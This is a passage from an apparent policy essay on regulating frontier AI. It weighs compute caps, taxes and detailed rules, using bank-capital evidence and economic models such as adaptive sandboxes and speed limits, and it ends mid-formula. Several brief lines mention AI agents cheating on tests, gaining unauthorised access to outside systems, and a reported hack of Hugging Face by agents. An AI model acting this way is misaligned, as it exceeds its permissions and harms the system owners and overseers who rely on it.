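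A cap also benefits less from low variance than equal weights do, because someone has to choose its level, whereas money can be divided equally without choosing a number. The thousandfold gap between the two ceilings described earlier reflects both different views about how strict to be and different guesses about where danger begins. If another committee with the same aims and evidence would have chosen a very different cap, the rule varies with who wrote it, much as a fitted rule varies with its sample.

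More frequent harms can provide plenty of data. A company predicting which requests will lead an agent to cheat or break into another system can learn from millions of transcripts, and a detailed predictor will probably beat a rule based on one fact. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a new model needs to know which models are dangerous, so each model is one case, however many transcripts it produces. Gray Swan's tracker covers 20 models, so an analyst who used 10 facts about each would have two cases per fact, well within the range in which simple counting has done well. For the same harm, a detailed rule might therefore be better for monitoring requests and a simple one for approving models.

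A regulator could test this directly:

1. Choose a harm that has happened often enough to count and resembles the feared one, such as agents gaining unauthorised access to outside systems.
2. Write down a simple rule, a detailed rule and something in between before looking at the newest models, so that nobody can adjust the rules to fit the results.
3. Fit the rules to older models and use them to predict how newer ones behave, since the chosen rule will apply to future models.
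4. Count false positives and false negatives separately, and weight each by the loss it causes.

The result would be evidence about catastrophe only if the same facts predict both kinds of harm, and they may not. A highly capable model might rarely cheat on tests and still be far more dangerous than a small model that cheats often but is too weak to cause a disaster.

Even if the simple rule made clearly fewer errors, that wouldn't show that the regulator should adopt a cap. A rule that classifies every model as harmless is as simple as possible and has no variance. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, this rule is right 99.9% of the time but misses every dangerous model.

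Fast-and-frugal trees show how equally simple rules can differ in strictness. Suppose a regulator asks three yes-or-no questions about each model. The answer to each is yes for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. As in the earlier comparison between a cap and no limit, letting a dangerous model through loses 500 and stopping a harmless one loses 80. For each of the four trees, the last column gives a share of dangerous models at which that tree has the lowest expected loss.

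| When the tree stops a model | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Best of the four if the share of dangerous models is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer is yes | 99% | 49% | 50% |
| The first answer is yes, or both of the others are | 93% | 23% | 20% |
| The first answer is yes, and so is at least one of the others | 77% | 7% | 10% |
| All three answers are yes | 51% | 1% | 1% |

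The second tree has the same structure as the one for heart patients. The regulator has to choose a tree and decide what happens to the models it flags. Doctors use their tree to decide who needs closer attention, and a regulator could similarly use the rule as a trigger for further testing. To justify a ban, an advocate needs separate evidence about how many of the flagged models are dangerous and how much harm they would do if developers could go ahead under supervision.

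## What bank capital rules show

Bank regulation is the closest thing to a real test of simple rules against detailed ones. Regulators have long measured the same banks both with a single ratio and with many risk estimates. Enough large banks failed in the financial crisis of 2007–09 for researchers to check which kind of measurement had better predicted the failures.

### How regulators measure a bank's capital

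A bank's capital is roughly the money that belongs to its shareholders rather than to depositors and other lenders. A bank with £100 of assets and £5 of capital can lose £5 before it owes more than it owns. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, here 5%, and it treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling company alike. A risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight when adding up the total. Aikman and colleagues explain that under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, banks needed capital worth 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Company loans had a weight of 100% and mortgages 50%, so a bank needed £8 of capital for every £100 it lent to companies and £4 for every £100 of mortgages.

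Critics complained that banks had a reason to keep the riskiest loans in each category, which needed no more capital than the safest. Basel II, agreed in 2004, offered two more detailed methods. Under the standardised approach, the weight on a company loan depends on the company's credit rating, and the bank needs between £1.60 and £12 per £100. Under the internal-model approach, the bank sorts borrowers into grades and estimates the probability, p, that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. A formula then sets capital at a level that losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years. Apart from an adjustment for the length of the loan, it is:

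capital = L × ( N[ (G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ] − p )

L is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and R measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The term with N is the default rate in an extremely bad year, and subtracting p leaves the part the bank did not expect.

The capital a bank needs depends heavily on p. If L is 45% and the loan has a standard length of two and a half years, the bank needs about £7.40 per £100 lent when p is 1%, but only £2.40 when p is 0.1%. A bank that lowers its own estimate of p from 1% to 0.1% can therefore cut its capital for that loan by about two-thirds.

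### The dog and the frisbee

Haldane and Madouros, both of the Bank of England, presented *The dog and the frisbee* to a meeting of central bankers in August 2012. A physicist would need equations to describe a frisbee's flight, but a dog catches it by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators trying to catch a financial crisis might also do better with simpler rules.

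The rulebook grew from 30 pages under Basel I to 347 under Basel II and 616 under Basel III, the agreement that followed the 2008 financial crisis. By 2012, a large bank needed several million calculations to work out its capital requirement, up from fewer than ten a generation earlier. Banks typically fitted their models of loan losses to 20 or 30 years of data, barely long enough to include one crisis, and their models of market losses to less than five years.

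Haldane and Madouros then compared the two kinds of ratio across about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later collapsed or needed government help. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. The simplest measure in the study, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, explained about ten times as much of the pattern of failures as the risk-weighted Basel ratio.

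Risk weights had also misled regulators about the system as a whole. According to a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, banks' leverage reached record levels before the crisis while their risk weights fell, with a correlation of −0.6 between the two.

People with very different politics welcomed the frisbee speech. Rehm recounts in *U.K.'s Haldane* that the *Wall Street Journal* concluded that regulators did not need more examiners, while an economics blog concluded that governments should break up the big banks. Haldane told Rehm that he was offering banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reform, so he did not intend simplicity as a favour to the industry.

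### A century of defaults, simulated

Comparing banks that failed with banks that survived can't show what would have happened under a different rule, so Aikman and colleagues ran a simulation, first published in 2014. They took the default rates of corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011 and cut the record into overlapping ten-year blocks, so that bad years would still come in clusters. They drew blocks at random to build 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. They gave an imaginary bank a portfolio of company loans like those of four large British banks, and counted the years in which its losses would have exceeded its capital under each rule. The internal model estimated default rates from the previous five years, the shortest period Basel II allowed.

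| Share of years in which losses exceed capital | Whole portfolio | B-rated loans | CCC-C loans (the riskiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I: one weight for all company loans | 0% | 1.2% | 30% |
| Standardised: weights by credit rating | 0% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Internal model | 1% | 1.9% | 6.4% |

Regulators had designed the internal-model formula to allow a breach in 0.1% of years, so the whole portfolio breached ten times as often as intended. But the fixed weights had an advantage, because capital requirements under the model were only two-thirds as high, and higher requirements prevent more breaches. Aikman and colleagues removed this advantage by rescaling the fixed weights so that each grade of loan needed the same capital, on average, as under the internal model, and the fixed weights still performed better. This is the most useful result for the argument about AI, because it shows a simple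 rule outperforming a detailed one that is equally strict.

The fixed weights did better because the model's capital requirements were badly timed. After five calm years, the model's data no longer include the last crisis, so it estimates low default rates and requires little capital just before the next one. After a crisis, when the worst has usually passed, it requires a lot. For B-rated loans, the model's requirement was breached more often than Basel I's, even though it was 50% higher on average. In a separate test, Aikman and colleagues held the average and variance of defaults constant but made extreme years more common, and the model's performance generally got worse.

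The result for the riskiest loans should caution advocates of simple rules, because a fixed number gives no protection if it is badly wrong. Weights of 100% and 150% were far too low for companies that in some years defaulted in very large numbers. Capital requirements under the internal model were two to three times as high, which corrected the error.

Aikman and colleagues also found two ways to fix the model. With about 20 years of data instead of five, it met its target of one breach in 1,000 years, though relying on older data could make it perform worse if the economy changed permanently. The second fix, which produced the best rule in the study, kept the detailed model but added a simple floor, so that it could never assume a default rate below half the historical average. With the floor, there were no breaches on loans rated from AA to B, and the bank generally needed less capital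 than under the standardised approach. For the riskiest loans, the floor cut the number and size of breaches by about a third.

The simulation leaves out how banks respond to the rules, which could make either kind of rule work less well. Fixed weights encourage banks to pick the riskiest loans in each category, while internal models let them choose convenient estimates. There is evidence of the second problem. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) cites research by Mariathasan and Merrouche showing that banks' reported riskiness declined when they adopted internal models, especially if they were short of capital.

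### Predicting which large banks would fail

Aikman and colleagues also extended the test from the frisbee speech to 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. For each of 11 indicators, they found the threshold that best separated the failures from the survivors. They scored each indicator by its hit rate, the share of failed banks it flagged, and its false-alarm rate, the share of survivors it flagged. The gap between the two rates would be zero for an indicator that flagged banks at random and 100 points for a perfect one.

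| Indicator at the end of 2006 | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, in points (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 40 |
| Market value of shares ÷ total assets | 40 |
| Amount borrowed from other institutions and markets | 40 |
| Loans ÷ deposits | 34 |
| Market value of shares ÷ risk-weighted assets | 30 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 22 |
| Net stable funding ratio, which weights each type of asset and funding | 14 |

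These figures are good evidence that the weights made the capital ratio a worse predictor. But the banks' reported ratios still used Basel I's few broad categories, so the test compares crude weights with no weights. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how Basel II's internal models performed in practice. The leverage ratio was a weaker predictor among the American banks in the sample, which already had to obey a leverage limit.

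A single indicator ignores most of the ways in which a bank can fail, so the researchers built a fast-and-frugal tree from four of them:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is the market value of its shares below 16.8% of risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Has it borrowed less than $177 billion from other institutions and markets? If so, clear it.
4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, flag it. Otherwise, clear it.

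The tree flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. A regression would have offset that against UBS's good scores on other measures. But the tree cleared the American bank Wachovia. Wachovia's large holdings of subprime mortgages helped cause its failure, and none of the four questions covers them.

Overall, the tree had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, compared with 74% and 35% for the leverage ratio alone. In a group with 42 failures and 74 survivors, the tree would catch three or four more failures than the leverage ratio but raise about 11 more false alarms. It is therefore the better rule only if missing a failure is at least three times as bad as a false alarm, which is probably true of large banks.

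Aikman and colleagues compared trees with regression by fitting both to a random 70% of the banks and testing them on the other 30%, repeating this 1,000 times. The trees, though simpler, performed about as well as regression, which is a more modest result than one might expect from the speech. With all four indicators, regression beat trees built by an algorithm, but not the tree the researchers designed using their own judgement. Without the third indicator, the algorithm's trees tended to beat regression.

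### Where more detail helped

Another Bank of England paper, Suss and Treitel's *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* (2019), was more favourable to complex methods. They used 31 facts about each bank and the economy to predict which of 170 British banks and building societies would be rated high-risk by supervisors a year later. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data, performed best of the six methods they compared. The table compares it with logistic regression, the usual method, when the regulator flags banks with an estimated probability of distress above 50% and when it flags those above 25%.

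| Method | Missed cases, 50% threshold | False alarms, 50% threshold | Missed cases, 25% threshold | False alarms, 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.7% | 33.6% | 2.2% | 73.0% |
| Logistic regression | 20.0% | 33.2% | 6.7% | 55.5% |

At the higher threshold, the random forest misses fewer cases with almost the same number of false alarms. At the lower threshold, it misses very few but flags nearly three-quarters of the sound banks. Suss and Treitel tested each method only on banks and quarters outside its training data, which makes the result more trustworthy than most in this field. Combining all six methods' predictions worked better still.

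Their data were much richer than those on the 116 large banks. They had 3,181 quarterly observations, and supervisors had rated the bank as high-risk in 57% of them. Given the tradeoff between bias and variance, a flexible method should do well with so many examples. All six methods did considerably worse when the researchers trained them on only eight quarters and tested them on later quarters, though the random forest still did best.

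The study doesn't refute the case for simple rules, because none of the six methods it tested was a one-number rule or a short decision tree. It also defined distress by supervisors' opinions rather than actual failure. The most important variable in the random forest was growth in average earnings across the UK, which can be used to identify a bad year but can't by itself be used to distinguish weak banks from strong ones.

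In their speech, Haldane and Madouros also examined about 8,500 American banks, mostly small, of which 442 failed. In this sample the ranking reversed, and the risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure while the leverage ratio did not. They offer two explanations. American banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would capture. Alternatively, small banks' risks may be easier to measure.

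They then tested how much data a detailed model of these banks would need by fitting models to random samples and predicting failures among the remaining banks. With samples of 100 banks, which would typically contain only about five failures, a model with five indicators predicted worse than any one of the five alone, and even worse than assigning every bank the average failure rate. With 1,000 banks, the model predicted better than the average rate but still worse than a single measure of liquidity, the share of assets a bank could quickly turn into cash.

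Yang studied 417 American bank failures from 2008 to 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio at large banks, while both ratios mattered at smaller ones. Earlier studies that Yang reviews had conflicting results. One, covering failures around 1990, found that the two ratios did equally well up to two years ahead but the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. Another, covering 1992 to 2012, found the leverage ratio slightly better.

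Detailed models can also help regulators decide where to put a simple limit. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?*, fitted seven kinds of model to data on American banks from 2000 to 2018. The four best were logistic regression and three tree-based methods. In the tree-based models, the probability of failure falls as capital rises, then levels off once the leverage ratio passes 10% and the risk-weighted ratio passes 15%. Durand and colleagues recommend making those two numbers the requirements and dropping some of the other rules, which would make regulation both simpler and much stricter.

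### Keeping the models and adding a backstop

After the crisis, regulators kept internal models but added simpler limits. Basel III introduced a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, which applies in addition to the risk-weighted requirements. In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes these agreements, added an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach. If that approach gives £100 billion, the bank's own models can't lower the figure below £72.5 billion.

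Some countries had already set their own floors. Aikman and colleagues report that mortgage risk weights had fallen as low as 5% at some European banks, and that Sweden responded with a minimum of 25%.

Each limit covers a weakness in the others. The leverage ratio guards against risks that everyone has underestimated, while the risk weights discourage banks from holding mainly the most dangerous assets, which the leverage ratio alone would allow. Yang also recounts an argument that a leverage ratio makes banks more honest about their risks, because a bank gains nothing by understating them once the leverage ratio determines how much capital it needs.

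### How a blunt ratio misfires

The leverage ratio works badly as a backstop if regulators set it so high that it becomes the main constraint. Suppose a bank has $50 of US government bonds with a risk weight of zero and $50 of company loans with a weight of 100%. If it must hold capital worth at least 8.5% of risk-weighted assets and 5% of total assets, the two rules require $4.25 and $5, so the leverage ratio is the binding rule. If the bank then replaces $5 of bonds with loans, it takes more risk and can expect a higher return, but it needs no extra capital because the risk-weighted requirement rises only to about $4.68. With a leverage requirement of 4%, the same exchange would have raised the bank's required capital by about 43 cents.

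American regulators loosened their leverage limit on the largest banks because, as the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) explains, a leverage ratio that regularly binds encourages banks to take on riskier business and withdraw from safe, low-profit activities. The regulators were particularly concerned about banks' willingness to trade US government bonds, a market on which much of the financial system depends. The original rule, adopted in 2014, required the banks' parent companies to keep a supplementary leverage ratio, which also counts commitments outside the balance sheet, above 5% (a basic 3% plus a 2% buffer). Their main banking subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalised.

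The new rule took effect in April 2026. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), it replaces the 2% buffer with half of a bank's surcharge for systemic importance, and caps the buffer at 1% for subsidiaries. A parent company with a surcharge of 1.5%, for example, now needs a ratio of 3.75% instead of 5%. The surcharge depends on a score for size, complexity and other features, so the limit is now more detailed as well as less strict. The regulators kept the limit, however, and still say that risk-based measures alone may be insufficient.

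### What carries over to AI

The banking evidence supports adding a simple minimum requirement to detailed rules when the regulated firms supply the risk estimates. AI regulators face a similar situation, since developers run many of the tests and report on their own risks. A comparable rule for AI would require certain safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, however reassuring the developer's assessment was. Banking offers much less support for using a cap alone, because fixed risk weights failed where they were set wrongly, and regulators who had seen the evidence chose to keep banks' risk models.

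The leverage ratio also has two advantages over a compute cap. First, it directly measures a bank's ability to absorb losses, since a bank with 3% capital fails if its assets lose more than 3% of their value. No similar calculation links training compute to catastrophe. Second, a bank that reaches its limit can expand by raising more capital, but a developer that reaches a compute cap can't buy the right to exceed it. Wrongly restricting a safe model could therefore prevent it from being built, whereas a wrongly restricted bank loses some profit.

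| Condition | In banking | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms supply the risk estimates and gain from low ones | Yes, through internal models | Shared |
| Calm periods can hide the danger | Yes, because defaults come in clusters | Probably shared, though nobody can measure it yet |
| There are few large firms to learn from | About 100 worldwide | Shared, with even fewer firms |
| Researchers can check rules against past failures | Yes, including 42 large banks | Lacking for catastrophes, available for smaller incidents |
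| A long record exists | Default rates since 1920 | Lacking, and old models may say little about new ones |
| The simple measure is part of what prevents failure | Yes, because capital absorbs losses | Lacking, because compute is only a proxy |
| A firm can meet the limit and still grow | Yes, by raising capital | Lacking under a cap, possible under a trigger |
| Regulators can correct a limit after a failure | Yes, as they did after 2009 | Uncertain, because the first catastrophe might be irreversible |

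## Choosing between a hard cap, a tax and detailed rules

Under a tax on training compute, an AI developer that expected large enough gains could pay the tax and keep training, much as a bank can grow by raising more capital. Since a tax can be as simple as a cap, evidence that simple rules work well doesn't help a regulator choose between the two. Economists have studied that choice since the 1970s, and several recent papers apply their work to AI.

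### When a quantity limit beats a tax

Martin Weitzman explains in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that if the regulator knew every cost and benefit, then for any cap, some tax would lead firms to the same result. The choice between them matters when the regulator is unsure how much restraint will cost the firms. A cap fixes the amount of restraint and lets the cost vary, while a tax fixes the price and lets the firms decide how much to restrain themselves.

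Suppose each extra unit of restraint brings b less benefit than the unit before it and costs c more. The regulator's estimate of the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, has an error with variance σ². Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the best tax over the best cap is then:

Δ = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

The tax is better when c is larger than b, and the cap is better when b is larger. For example, suppose b is 3, c is 1, and the marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected. Then σ² is 4 and Δ is −4, so the cap is better. If the cost is 2 higher, firms should ideally restrain half a unit less than planned, but under the tax they restrain two units less. The cap leaves restraint half a unit too high, at a loss of 0.5, while the tax leaves it 1.5 units too low, at a loss of 4.5. If b were 0.5 instead, the tax would be better by 1.

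Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some airlines could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price would be worse, since too few planes might turn up and people would die. At the other extreme, Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that economists who apply his formula to carbon dioxide strongly favour taxes. Five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the total in the atmosphere, so each extra tonne does about the same damage.

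Advocates of an AI cap have to argue that scaling is more like the rescue, with disaster just beyond some point. Even then, a sharp threshold favours a cap only if the regulator knows roughly where it is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, each step through the range adds the same expected harm, so b is zero and the formula favours a tax. Minimax regret, by contrast, led to a complete ban when nobody knew where the threshold was.

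The formula also contains no term for uncertainty about the danger. If that uncertainty is unrelated to the cost of restraint, it makes a cap and a tax worse by the same amount. This weakens the deep-uncertainty argument for a cap, which is mostly about danger. The argument regains some force if danger and the cost of restraint rise together, because developers will then pay the tax and keep scaling the most profitable systems, which are also the most dangerous.

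Weitzman compares only one fixed price with one fixed quantity, and notes that a combination, such as a price with a ceiling on quantity, must do at least as well as either. Other economists have argued that a sufficiently flexible tax schedule can do better than any quantity limit. A cap is an extreme tax schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate beyond it. In the best recent work, economists therefore let the regulator choose any schedule and study when a cap is the best choice.

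### A developer that knows more than the regulator

The November 2025 version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* gives the most direct theoretical support for hard limits on AI. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it cannot undo the scaling. More scaling is better for society if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it ignores some of the harm, keeps a large share of the gains or is racing its competitors.

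The regulator and the firm both learn as the technology grows. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and may see more, but the regulator doesn't know what else the firm will learn, how quickly, or exactly how much risk it will accept. The regulator can set any tax or subsidy for stopping at each level, and adjust it as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guarantee, meaning the highest average result for society when the firm's learning and preferences are as unfavorable as possible.

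They propose an "adaptive sandbox". A firm can scale up to a limit without paying extra but can't go beyond it, and the regulator loosens or tightens the limit as it learns. The name comes from financial regulation, where British officials proposed sandboxes in 2015 to let firms test new products on a small scale.

In a simple invented example, a developer can stay at today's scale or move up to level 1 and then to level 2. Both sides initially think there is a 70% chance that the technology is safe.

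| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society if safe | 10 | 30 |
| Value to society if harmful | −10 | −100 |
| Value to the developer if safe | 10 | 30 |
| Value to the developer if harmful | −1 | −10 |

On average, level 1 is worth 4 to society and level 2 is worth −9. The developer expects 6.7 from level 1 and 18 from level 2, so without regulation it goes to level 2. A regulator in charge of development would stop at level 1, so the cap should be set there.

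If a developer learns nothing new at level 1, a tax of 12 on reaching level 2 has the same effect as the hard cap. The developer would expect only 6 from level 2 after tax, so it would stop at level 1. But the two rules give very different results if the developer learns something at level 1.

| What the developer learns at level 1 | Average value to society with the cap | Average value to society with the tax |
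|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| A little, through a 1-in-30 chance of discovering harm | 4 | −6 |
| Whether the technology is safe | 4 | 18 |

In the middle row, a developer that discovers no harm raises its estimate of the chance that the technology is safe from 70% to about 72%, just enough to make paying the tax worthwhile. Society would want the developer to continue only if the chance were above 82%.

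A tax of about 14.7 would fix this. The developer would then continue only when society wanted it to, and the tax would do at least as well as the cap in every row. But the regulator can calculate that figure only if it knows how much of the harm the developer takes into account. If the developer ignored harm completely, it would pay the tax and continue once its confidence reached 74%, and society could again expect to lose almost 5. A cap doesn't require this knowledge, so Koh and Sanguanmoo's result holds for any developer more willing to take risks than society.

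### Why the guarantee can't be beaten

The first of the proof's two steps shows that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would get by running development itself with only its own information. The firm might learn nothing beyond what the regulator knows, and then the regulator could make the same decisions itself and do at least as well. In the example, this upper limit is 4.

The second step shows that the sandbox always achieves that maximum. If the firm continues to the limit, the result is the same as if the regulator had been in charge. If the firm stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything that makes it stop would also make a regulator with the same information stop. Stopping early is therefore at least as good for society as continuing to the limit.

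This second step works only if the firm stops because of its beliefs about the technology, so the tax below the limit has to be zero. With a tax of 7 on reaching level 1, a developer that had learned nothing about the technology would not start, and society would lose an expected gain of 4. To see why a subsidy is also harmful, suppose the developer finds out before it starts whether the technology is safe. Under the cap alone, it goes to level 1 only if the technology is safe, and society gets 7 on average. With a subsidy of 2 for reaching level 1, it goes there even when it knows the technology is harmful, and society gets only 4 on average.

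The subsidised rule still meets the guarantee of 4, so a regulator who cared only about the worst case would have no reason to reject it. Koh and Sanguanmoo reject it because the sandbox dominates it, meaning that the sandbox does at least as well whatever the firm learns and wants, and better in some cases. They prove that the sandbox also dominates every other rule that offers the best guarantee and doesn't switch back and forth between penalising and rewarding further scaling. The proof doesn't cover rules that lack the guarantee, such as the tax of 12, which easily beats the cap if the developer learns the truth.

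"No tax" here also rules out only charges that rise or fall with scale. A flat licence fee is compatible with the result, provided it isn't so high that the firm decides not to take part. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Koh and Sanguanmoo assumed that the regulator wanted to raise revenue and found that a fixed entry fee with a hard quota was best.

The sandbox is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would certainly be at least as good and possibly better. If the firm stops early, the regulator can infer that the firm has seen bad news and doesn't want to push it to continue. If the firm reaches the limit and wants to continue, the regulator can't tell whether it has good reasons or has become only slightly more confident. Under a rule with subsidies, the regulator would be tempted to cancel them partway through to see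 which firms were continuing only for the money. When scaling happens in a finite number of steps, the sandbox is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee. But time consistency doesn't protect a limit from lobbying, because the regulator in the model always wants what is best for society.

### Weak optimism

Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for the problem in the middle row of the table. They prove that, for a wide class of rules without a hard limit, it is the worst way for a firm to learn. The firm either discovers that the technology is harmful or, when no bad news arrives, becomes just confident enough to take the next step. It ends up scaling a safe technology all the way and a harmful one as far as it can before the bad news comes.

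The paper describes this outcome as maximising "false positives", meaning harmful technologies that firms develop too far. A regulator who thinks of a false positive as stopping something harmless would call these false negatives. Anyone who cites the paper as showing that hard limits prevent false positives should explain which meaning they are using, because a hard limit creates more false positives in the regulator's sense. In the third row of the table, society loses 14 because the cap stops a developer that has learned the truth.

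Weak optimism is plausible for AI because catastrophes are rare and sudden. Each year without one is evidence of safety, but it may be weak. Koh and Sanguanmoo observe that many scientists at the frontier say they fear powerful AI but keep building it, as a firm in this position would.

The losses from using a tax can be very large. In one example, consumption grows exponentially with scale if the technology is safe and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful. The regulator's coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much someone dislikes gambles, is 2. Under a tax proportional to scale, the worst-case loss levels off as the greatest possible scale increases if the developer's coefficient is 1.6, but grows without limit if it is 1.4. This unlimited growth depends on harm being able to outgrow benefits indefinitely. If there is a worst possible outcome and the harm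 it does is finite, the loss is finite too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that even a Bayesian regulator who thinks the worst kind of learning is unlikely would want a hard limit somewhere. This holds when the regulator averages over many possible kinds of learning and developers, its probabilities are spread widely enough, and very large scales are possible. They also argue that a hard limit sacrifices little. If the regulator learns quickly, it will soon raise a limit that is too low, and if it learns slowly, other rules are exposed to weak optimism. The argument about slow learning is less convincing for a regulator with good reason to think that developers learn a lot from scaling, since that regulator would be giving up something like the 18 in the table.

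### What the theorem leaves open

The limit in the theorem is the level at which the regulator would stop if it were in charge. To find that level, the regulator needs a probability that the technology is harmful. In the example, the limit is level 2 if that probability is below 18%, which means nothing is stopped. The limit is level 1 if the probability is between 18% and 50%, and a complete ban if it is above 50%. Regulators who accept the whole proof could therefore still choose different policies if they assign different probabilities to harm.

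The theorem deals with uncertainty about the developer but assumes there is no deep uncertainty about the technology. The firm and the regulator even start with the same probability. Yet Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which experts' estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their result supports using a hard limit, but the regulator needs another basis for deciding how strict to make it.

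The limit in the theorem should change with everything the regulator learns, including test results and incidents, so setting it could take as much information as a detailed rule. It stays fixed only if the regulator learns nothing. The theorem does justify not asking the firm to report what it has learned, because those reports can't improve the guarantee. That counts against relying on developers' own safety assessments, but not against tests that the regulator runs itself.

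Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results are not an endorsement of quantity limits "tout court". Regulators can set limits too strictly, as critics say they have for drug trials, or too loosely, as critics say they have for AI. Drug trials already use something like the sandbox. A company tests a new drug on more people in each phase, can stop at any time, and needs permission to begin the next phase. But drug regulators can learn from randomised trials on many similar patients, whereas nobody knows how much we can learn from today's AI models about much more capable ones.

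### Limits on speed

Regulators can also learn by waiting. Some side effects appear only with time, and safety researchers may find ways to prevent harm before developers scale further. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the same two economists, lets both sides learn from scaling and from the passage of time. It finds that the rule with the best guarantee is a series of ceilings, one for each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. As before, there is no tax below the ceiling, and the regulator sets each ceiling where it would stop scaling if the decision were its own.

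A developer that goes more slowly than the rule allows gives up gains now to see what it will learn later. If waiting is worthwhile for a developer that likes risk, it is worthwhile for society too.

Despite the name, the rule doesn't fix a maximum growth rate for each developer. If the ceilings are 1, 3 and 9 units in successive years, a developer that stays at 1 for the first two years may jump to 9 in the third. Preventing sudden jumps would require an additional rule that the theorem doesn't cover.

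The case for slowing down becomes stronger if time makes the technology safer. The economists extend the model so that a harmful technology can become safe, though this is less likely at larger scales. The best speed limit then allows time for safety work as well as for learning. The AI Futures Project applies a similar idea in its proposal that companies automate research only with models at least nine months old.

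In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. That may be right, but an absence of disaster can also produce weak optimism, and a month later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

### When nobody knows who does the harm

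Regulators may also be unsure which developers are dangerous. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator who knows the average harm per unit of an activity and the demand for it, but not whether harm per unit is higher or lower among those who want it most.

Suppose nine developers each use 1 unit of compute and a tenth uses 11, and the harm per unit, averaged across the ten developers, is 1. If the harm per unit is the same for every developer, total harm is 20. If the largest developer causes all the harm, its harm per unit must be 10, and total harm is 110. A tax that led every developer to cut its use by a fifth would reduce that worst case to 88, while a ceiling of 3 units per developer would reduce it to 30 without affecting the other nine.

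Kang proves that when the relationship between private value and harm is unknown, the rule with the best worst-case outcome is a cap with no tax below it. The same is true if those who value the activity most are known to do more harm per unit. If they are known to do less, the best rule is a uniform tax equal to the average harm. Kang's model lets the regulator choose any payment schedule, so the result answers the objection that economists have compared caps only with crude taxes. Kang also finds that a quantity limit is the more robust choice under the kind of uncertainty that Weitzman studied.

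The developers that gain most from compute are probably building the most capable AI systems. This suggests that they do more harm per unit of compute, which supports a ceiling. But they may also have the best safeguards, and if a regulator could show that these made them less dangerous per unit, a tax would be better. The case for a ceiling also weakens if the harm per unit has a known maximum. Kang shows this for beneficial activities, where a subsidy with two rates can replace the floor on quantity. For a harmful activity, the equivalent would presumably be a low tax up to some level and a high one beyond it.

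Kang, like Koh and Sanguanmoo, assumes that the regulator knows one important number, in this case the average harm. Epidemiologists can estimate the average benefit of a vaccination, Kang's main example, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the catastrophic harm from a unit of training compute.

### Testing before release

A permanent cap may be unnecessary if developers can withdraw a system after releasing it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic about harm than the regulator and can try out a system on a limited group of users. They find that under the best policy, the regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited test. After a test, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

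Taxes fail in the model because the regulator and developers disagree about how much harm to expect. If the regulator makes developers pay for whatever harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. A tax in advance could correct for this, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. If both sides had the same beliefs, making developers pay for actual harm would work perfectly, provided they could pay the full bill, which a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not.

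The size of the test matters because a larger one reveals more but exposes more people. Guerreiro and colleagues give a formula for it:

test size = κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

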